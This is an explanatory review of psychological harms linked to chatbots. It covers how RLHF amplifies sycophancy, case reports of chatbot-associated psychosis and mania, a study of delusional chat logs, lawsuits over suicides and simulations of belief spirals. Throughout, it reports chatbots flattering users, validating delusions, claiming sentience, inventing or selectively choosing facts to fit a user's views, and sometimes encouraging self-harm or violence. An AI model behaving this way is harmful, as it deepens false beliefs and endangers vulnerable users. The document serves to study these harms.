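# Psychological harms of chatbots: acute episodes and gradual changes in thinking and dependence

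## What psychological harms have been linked to chatbots, and what separates acute from gradual ones?

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to hold open-ended conversations. Companies sell some chatbots as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and others as companions with a name and a personality, such as Replika. In practice these uses overlap, since many people confide in assistants. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily.

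Clinicians, relatives and journalists have reported users who became delusional, manic or suicidal during long exchanges with chatbots. Such a crisis is an acute episode if it has an identifiable onset, over hours to weeks, and would lead a clinician to intervene. Researchers have also measured smaller shifts in regular users' attachment, judgement, trust, effort and skill. Such a shift is a gradual change if it builds up over repeated use, and it may never reach a clinical threshold. The evidence on acute episodes consists largely of case reports, while the evidence on gradual changes comes mostly from surveys and experiments, so the two can rarely be compared directly.

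### How training on approval produces agreement

A language model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The user's earlier claims are part of the input, so they influence the reply. No step checks a claim against an outside record unless the company adds a search tool.

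Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses, according to a company description reproduced in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see two replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will like, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards replies with high scores. If people tend to choose replies that take the user's side, the chatbot drifts towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant.

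Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this drift occurs. In their idealised model, training changes the probability p of a reply y as follows:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(β × r(y))

Here r is the reward score, β is the strength of the training, and ∝ means "in proportion to". In an invented example, a model at first endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and agreeing replies score 1 while correcting replies score 0. Training raises the share of agreeing replies to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2. If the model had at first endorsed the belief in only 1% of its replies, training with β at 1 would raise that share to about 3%, because the training would have so little agreement to multiply.

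Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions on which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then drew several replies per question and kept only the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, so training on approval can also make a chatbot more willing to correct people.

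It is less clear that human raters are the main source of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But on false claims about moral and interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and slightly negative in a collection from paid annotators in five countries. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe operates question by question, so a weak overall preference for agreement does not rule out a strong one on the personal topics that people bring to a chatbot for comfort. The Meta team did not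 train a model on these choices, so they could not measure how much training would magnify the preferences.

Developers also use language models as raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that validate the user's views. The team picked 20 values likely to have this side effect and trained a small model on criteria that promoted each value or its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. The difference is modest, especially since the team had selected the values to produce it.

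On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it began to withdraw three days later. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The later post-mortem, in a passage that Willison quotes, mentions a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including one to memory, had together made the model more sycophantic.

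### What memory, voice and constant availability add

Many chatbots keep notes on a user and insert them into later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. The models differed even more without a profile, with rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of chatbot can matter more than its memory. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed in 34.2% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% where the user seemed open to it, so people who are less inclined to accept correction may receive less of it.

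Similar evidence comes from real conversations. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversation from 38 people and found that agreement increased most when models had a memory profile of the user (45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The sample is small, and the size of the effect varied with the model and the type of context.

Spoken replies make an exchange with a chatbot resemble a telephone call, which is a reason to suspect stronger attachment but does not by itself establish it. A chatbot is also always available, which removes the limits friends impose when they sleep or lose patience. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) describes a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in four countries, many of whom cited the constant availability of AI tools. Respondents still ranked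 those close to them first, and 68% found it easy to discuss their problems with friends.

### How many people use chatbots for support or company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, based on a narrow wording. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of 18-to-29-year-olds use them for emotional support, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over.

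*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts AI companion use at 27% of US adult internet users, but it counts anyone who has used AI for amusement. Only a fifth of that group turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adults online and close to Pew's figure for companionship.

British figures look higher. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but that is a share of regular users and counts help with decisions as support. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found national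 rates between 20% and 59% across the US and six European countries.

Children are heavy users too. Common Sense Media (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Over a third of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and one in five said a month without it would be hard.

These figures do not cover everyone chatbots might affect. People who use chatbots only for work or homework can still come to trust them too much or lose skills, and such use is far more common than companionship.

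### The reported effects

Several of the terms in this section have narrower meanings in psychiatry than in everyday speech. A delusion is a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) and disorganised thought. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, in which a person typically sleeps little, talks fast and takes uncharacteristic risks. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use. The label also appears in professional publications, such as the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026).

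The terms for gradual changes are newer and less settled. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to a tool, and deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Disempowerment potential is the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values.

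The table lists the effects with their usual course, which individual cases may not follow.

| Reported effect | What it looks like | Usual onset | Who tends to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Unshakeable belief in, say, a secret mission or a great discovery | Days to weeks | Relatives, then a clinician |
| Mania | Little sleep, racing ideas, reckless plans | Days to weeks | Relatives, then a clinician |
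| Suicidal crisis | Intent, a plan or an attempt | Hours to weeks | A relative or clinician, sometimes too late |
| Grief when a model is changed or withdrawn | Mourning, as after the loss of a person | At once, after a slow attachment | The user |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Weeks to months | The user, if anyone |
| Withdrawal from people | Fewer calls and meetings | Months | Friends and relatives |
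| Shifted judgement | Greater certainty of being in the right | One conversation or many | Usually nobody |
| Misplaced trust | Acceptance of wrong answers without checking | Weeks to months | Nobody, until an error comes to light |
| Reduced effort | Giving up sooner, delegating more | One session or many | The user or a teacher |
| Lost skill | Poorer work without the tool | Months to years | Nobody, until the tool is missing |

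Grief over the loss of an AI companion is the least familiar of these harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 that seemed to describe harm from AI, and found steady growth in posts about losing an AI companion. The count is rough, because only 70% of the selected posts in a hand-checked sample concerned such harm. Even short interruptions can cause distress. The AI Security Institute saw spikes of negative posts in a forum for users of the companion app Character.AI when the service was down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

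*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that link AI use to weaker recall, less critical thinking and poorer performance without AI. It also includes studies in which AI-generated practice questions improved students' recall, so how people use AI seems to matter as much as how much they use it.

### Four ways in which the harms differ

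Acute harms differ from gradual ones most obviously in how quickly they begin. A family can often name the week a manic episode began, but a student's ability to write an essay unaided fades too gradually for anyone to date its loss.

Harms that develop quickly are usually more severe. Acute episodes can lead to hospitalization or death, while most gradual changes leave a person able to work and look after themselves. Questionnaires can make the two hard to tell apart. In the Elon University survey, 15% of companion users said that AI at times made them feel less in touch with reality. This figure is not a rate of psychosis, because people in a psychotic state often lack the insight to recognize that they are losing touch with reality.

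Acute harms tend to affect fewer people than gradual ones. Even a very rare crisis will produce many cases among hundreds of millions of users, but an experiment with a few hundred volunteers will hardly ever include one. A small change in judgement could affect a large share of users, and an experiment of that size may be enough to detect it.

Who notices the harm is perhaps the least studied of the four, and it determines which harms are recorded. A psychotic episode may be noted in a hospital file, and a relative may complain of being neglected, but a user who has become a little too sure of being right has no reason to report anything. Users can also tell a chatbot about their distress instead of telling people who would act on it. In the Elon University survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one described it as a place to "vent my suicidal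 feelings without fear of judgment or action". A fifth had asked AI whether their own use of it was healthy.

The four do not always vary together. In a hypothetical case, a widower talks to a companion app every evening for a year and gradually stops calling his sister. The company then retires the model, and within a week he attempts suicide. His dependence grew slowly and unnoticed, yet the outcome was severe. By the definitions above, the year was a gradual change and the final week an acute episode. A hospital file that began with the attempt would leave out the year of growing dependence.

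A student might become convinced over two sleepless nights, with a chatbot's encouragement, that she has overturned a law of physics. On the third day she sleeps, shows a friend her notes and drops the idea. Her belief began as quickly as many acute episodes do, but it was not a delusion, because she gave it up when she met an objection, and no clinician would have needed to step in.

### Harm, coincidence and the direction of cause

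An effect that appears during chatbot use was not necessarily caused by the chatbot. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 US pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Pupils who used AI when in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautioned that AI might be making these pupils worse, or that pupils already in distress might be more likely to turn to AI. The second possibility is reverse causation, in which the harm or its early signs cause heavy use. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest an influence in both directions.

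Confounding is a different problem, in which a third factor leads to both the chatbot use and the harm. Insomnia, for example, can lead a person to talk to a chatbot at night when nobody else is available, and it can also help bring on mania. Chatbot use would then precede many manic episodes even if it had contributed to none of them.

Researchers often look for a dose-response relationship, a change in the effect as the amount or intensity of exposure rises. If the effect rises steadily with exposure, a causal link is more plausible, but reverse causation is still possible because people who are more unwell may talk to the chatbot for longer.

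For gradual changes, the size of the difference matters as much as its cause. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. If chatbot users averaged 52 on a loneliness scale and non-users averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10 points, d would be 0.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 58% of users would be lonelier than the average non-user, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A clinician could not detect a shift this small in a single patient.

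## What happened in the documented acute cases?

Psychiatrists have published accounts of a few acute episodes in enough detail to follow them from the first conversations to recovery or relapse. The patients range from a man with no known risk factor to one who was using the kinds of drugs that had made him psychotic before. Chat logs and lawsuits document many more people, but researchers and courts usually know less about their health.

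### Three patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. In it, psychiatrists in San Francisco reviewed the records and chat logs of a 26-year-old woman. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function, though she had never used a chatbot before. She had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and a grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

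She began using GPT-4o after being on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it some routine questions, but also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". Its replies included warnings that it could not replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but also a long list of his traces online and a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, one reply read: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

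Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. Her delusions resolved on the third, cariprazine, which she took with a sedative for sleep. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, and her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

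Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred, asked it for therapy and had long conversations about their relationship. Three months later, after she had lost sleep because of air travel, the delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, recovered on cariprazine and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

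In drug safety, a reaction that stops when a patient gives up a drug and returns when she resumes it is good evidence that the drug caused it. This relapse is weaker evidence about the chatbot, because the lost sleep, the stimulant and the antidepressant returned along with it, and she was no longer taking the antipsychotic. ChatGPT had also moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues judge that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this makes it more plausible that her chatbot use and her delusions merely coincided. For the first episode, though, they conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped to form the delusions, whereas a television set that a patient believes is sending messages is only the subject of a delusion.

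*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a case in which competing explanations are harder to find, because the patient, a man in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to deeply personal matters, beginning with advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, with delusions of grandeur (belief in one's own exceptional importance) and of reference (belief that unrelated events carry a personal meaning).

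His delusions centred on the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. He was convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that a method he had found for predicting the stock market would protect Europe. ChatGPT's replies consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. As his behaviour grew more erratic, he entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Doctors there found no physical illness or drug use, and gave him benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

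Munkholm and Østergaard see the case as evidence that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is stronger evidence than the San Francisco case because it doesn't involve the earlier diagnoses or the stimulant. But a first manic episode often occurs in a person's twenties, sometimes without a visible trigger, and some of the intense chatbot use may have been an early symptom of the mania.

Karthik Sarma, one of the San Francisco psychiatrists, illustrated this possibility for López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* with the example of a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a sign of the illness and don't cause it. Sarma also thinks that a chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or might hasten or worsen an illness that was coming anyway. These possibilities would look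 much the same to a doctor who first sees the patient on the day of admission.

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with a history of anxiety who did freelance work with AI. His father said that he had been working longer and longer hours and sleeping very little. After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, where he felt that unseen forces were targeting him because of his AI work, and he called the police. Drugs are an obvious explanation, since he had previously become psychotic on anabolic steroids and cannabis.

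In the emergency department he spoke of AI "quantum research" and symbols he generated, one of which reminded him of one from his childhood. Laboratory tests supported his father's report that he used cannabis and testosterone. He declined admission, and because he posed no imminent threat to anyone, state law did not allow the hospital to keep him. He left the next day after refusing further psychiatric care, and Caldwell and Ho report no later outcome.

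The drugs alone could have caused the psychosis, and patients have long built new technology into their delusions. Caldwell and Ho nevertheless think AI probably made his symptoms worse, because he felt driven to work with it at the expense of sleep. They quote none of the replies he received, so it is unclear whether a chatbot also encouraged his beliefs. Even a chatbot that consistently contradicted him could have worsened his symptoms by keeping him awake.

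### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined far more conversations, though without medical records. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to fill in a survey and upload their logs. They advertised through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Further logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants.

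The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining 19 users had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the logs identified the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine logs included discussions of AI sentience. One person who was writing a screenplay fell in love with a character that the chatbot played. Another relied on a chatbot's mistaken account of physics, came to believe in an invention for seeing into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One participant, who thought that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

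The researchers read through logs and drew up 28 codes, each defining a feature that a message might have, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. The team usually counted a score of seven or more as a match, but required at least nine for the codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

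The researchers then checked the model against their own judgement. For each code, they drew ten messages that the model had marked and ten at random, 560 in all, and three people labelled each message without seeing the model's label. The model's label matched the majority's on 77.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.57 between the model and the majority. A related measure of agreement among the human raters was 0.61.

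The model therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it marked too many matches. Of the 280 messages drawn at random, the model marked 49 as matches, while a majority of the human reviewers marked only 25. Most of the rates in the table are therefore probably too high, by an amount that varies by code.

| What the message contains | Share in Moore and colleagues |
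|---|---|
| Any form of sycophancy, as the team defined it | Over 70% or over 80% of chatbot messages (the paper has both figures) |
| Grand significance attributed to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| A summary of what the user has just said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| A claim that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
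| Delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The figure for sycophancy also depends on a broad definition, which counts replies that summarise what a user has said to show understanding, as therapists do. The data also come heavily from a few people, with one user's logs containing 31% of all the messages and two users' logs containing nearly half.

All 19 users expressed some form of friendship towards the chatbot and treated it as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at a similar point. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk could prolong a conversation or result from heavy use.

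The researchers checked statements about suicide and violence more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. After suicidal statements, chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings 66.2% of the time, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

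Chatbots resisted violent statements less often, and discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases in a chart, but 17% in their text. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

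The researchers reviewed the users' statements line by line, but not all the replies. Because there were so few statements, a handful of misread replies could shift these percentages by several points. Even so, the lower figure for encouraging violence is serious, because a reply that encourages violence is a failure regardless of how chatbots treat other users.

Most of the other rates need to be compared with rates among equally heavy users who stayed well, but the study has no comparison group. For example, if chatbots hinted at sentience in 21% of their messages to the users studied and in 2% of their messages to equally heavy users who stayed well, such hints would be a promising warning sign. If the second figure were 20%, the hints would be almost useless to a clinician. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they could not make the comparison within their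 own sample.

The 19 cases also cannot show how common such episodes are, because the participants volunteered after they or their relatives came to believe that a chatbot had done harm. People who recovered quietly had little reason to come forward, and people who were still deluded might not have thought that anything was wrong. Only four participants gave their age or sex. The team had no official diagnoses, so it could not tell who had been ill before their first conversation with a chatbot. According to López González, researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, which would provide some of the missing information.

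### Deaths and lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. A complaint sets out one side's allegations. A judge who refuses to dismiss it on legal grounds has generally assumed that the alleged facts are true and decided only that they would justify a claim. A settlement ends the case without establishing what happened. None of the outcomes below includes a finding, made by a judge or jury after weighing the evidence, that a chatbot contributed to a death.

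Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States, in a filing attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the suit will not produce a verdict on the chatbot's role in his death.

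Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had become withdrawn after losing his place on a basketball team and moving to online schooling because of a bowel condition. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started telling it about suicidal thoughts two months later. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

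OpenAI denies responsibility. The company argues that the boy had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, looked for information elsewhere, and got around its warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character. It also points out that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times. Both sides may be describing the same logs accurately, since Moore and colleagues found both referrals to help and encouragement of self-harm within one small set of conversations. The logs alone are not enough to determine how much difference the replies made to a boy who was already at risk.

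In the third case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user and former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, which represents her estate, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, alleging that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

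On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on its overlap with the bank's suit in a California state court. The state case concerns the killing and the federal case concerns the suicide, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

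The Raine case and the bank's suit are now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026 a state judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered the coordination of 12 California suits against OpenAI, over the opposition of the Raines and the bank, and paused them all until a trial judge could take over. The plaintiffs in seven of the suits had asked for the order. Four of those suits concern people who died, and the other three were brought by people who say ChatGPT harmed them. Their lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability fostered dependency. If they are right, a gradual change would be part of the explanation for the acute harm. The Superior Court of California order decides how the courts will handle the cases and does not rule on these allegations.

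The number of suits has grown quickly. By late July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The increase does not measure how often chatbots cause harm, because publicity and lawyers' search for clients also affect how many families sue.

On 14 October 2026, four more people or their representatives sued OpenAI, along with the attorneys general of eight states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that cover suicide, paranoia, delusions and damage to critical thinking. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A court could uphold that charge without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular person's crisis.

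## How could a conversation strengthen a false belief?

The San Francisco patient began by asking whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself, and soon believed that she could communicate with him. The most common explanation for such a change is a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen the belief. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this "bidirectional belief amplification" in *Technological folie à deux*, whose title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative, and some steps of the loop have much better support than others.

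### The steps of the loop

Chatbot use that ends in a crisis often begins with office work, study or homework. Useful answers build trust, and the user moves on to personal or philosophical questions. The man who first used ChatGPT for his master's thesis followed this pattern. At some point the user voices an unusual idea. People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable then, because they tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, a bias psychologists call jumping to conclusions.

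The chatbot then affirms the idea and adds to it. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) distinguish sycophancy from generating new material based on the user's own history and ideas. They cite media reports about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The chatbot claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Besides agreeing with his suspicion, this reply gave him new details that he could take as further evidence.

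The user returns with more conviction, partly because the reply seems like a second opinion from a knowledgeable outsider. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. People also give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, and they reason towards conclusions that comfort them. A bereaved sister, for example, has a strong reason to accept a reply that makes her brother feel closer.

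Earlier parts of a conversation influence later replies, because the model's input includes the chatbot's previous agreement as well as the user's claims. The model can also keep playing a role that the conversation has set up, such as a prophet or a lost relative. But chatbots often back down when challenged, so if a user starts to doubt the belief, the chatbot may agree with the doubt, which might sometimes end the cycle of reinforcement.

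Finally, long sessions cut into sleep and take time away from people who might question the belief. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no earlier mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal as risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use may increase. But six of the seven articles on AI psychosis in that review were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users, so none measured these effects in patients.

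*Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) offers a philosophical explanation of why reminding users that the chatbot is a program does not stop the conversation from strengthening a false belief. The conversation appears to have a partner who listens and understands, yet nobody is there. A lonely or grieving user can resolve this conflict by deciding that the partner exists but that someone is restraining or silencing it. A disclaimer then looks like proof of the restraint. The argument fits the San Francisco case, in which the chatbot's warnings did not stop the delusion from growing, but Brosnahan and Lipińska did not test it on users.

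### How small pushes add up

It is easiest to see the effect of repeated agreement in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each agreement from the chatbot multiplies the odds by a factor k:

odds after n agreements = starting odds × kⁿ

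k = P(chatbot agrees, if the claim is true) / P(chatbot agrees, if the claim is false)

Suppose a user gives a false claim a 1% chance of being true and doubles the odds each time the chatbot agrees with it. Ten agreements multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them from 1:99 to about 10:1, which is a probability of about 91%. If a more cautious user multiplies the odds by only 1.2 each time, ten agreements raise the probability to about 6%, but fifty raise it to about 99%. A long enough conversation can therefore make someone almost certain even if they give each reply very little weight.

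A factor of 1.2 would be right for a chatbot that endorsed 90% of true claims and 75% of false ones. If the chatbot agrees whether or not a claim is true, the factor k is 1 and the belief should stay at 1% however often it agrees. The formula also treats each agreement as independent evidence, but replies within one conversation are not independent, because the model computes each one from text that contains the earlier ones. Fifty agreements from one chatbot are therefore much weaker evidence than agreement from fifty independent experts.

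### Simulations of a rational user

The odds calculation leaves out the user's influence on the chatbot. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, included it in a model of a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The user and the chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

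1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In a share π of rounds it gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. In the other rounds it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
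4. The user revises her belief and the next round begins.

In the basic version, the user starts out 50% confident in the false answer and assumes that the chatbot always picks its facts at random. Each fact that favours the false answer multiplies her odds on it by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). If the chatbot gives twelve more facts for the false answer than against it, her confidence passes 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

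The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates of sycophancy. When the chatbot was never sycophantic, very few simulated users spiralled into a false belief. When it always was, half of them did, because it backed whichever side they happened to favour early on. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, more users spiralled than when none were. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled users less often than one that invented facts to suit their opinions.

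Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from inventing anything. This lowered the rate of spirals, but not to the baseline, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing among true facts. If a user doubts vaccines, for example, the chatbot can report one child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a large study that found no harm. With the researchers' settings, at least one of the two facts the chatbot can choose from favours the false answer in 64% of rounds, whereas a random pick would favour it in only 40%. If the chatbot always selects this way, the average reply starts to push a user further into the falsehood once she is about 71% convinced of it.

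The researchers also modelled users who had been warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated from its replies how often it was. Far fewer of these users spiralled. The rate was still above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it declined as that share rose from 60%, because near-constant agreement is easy to detect. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to spot.

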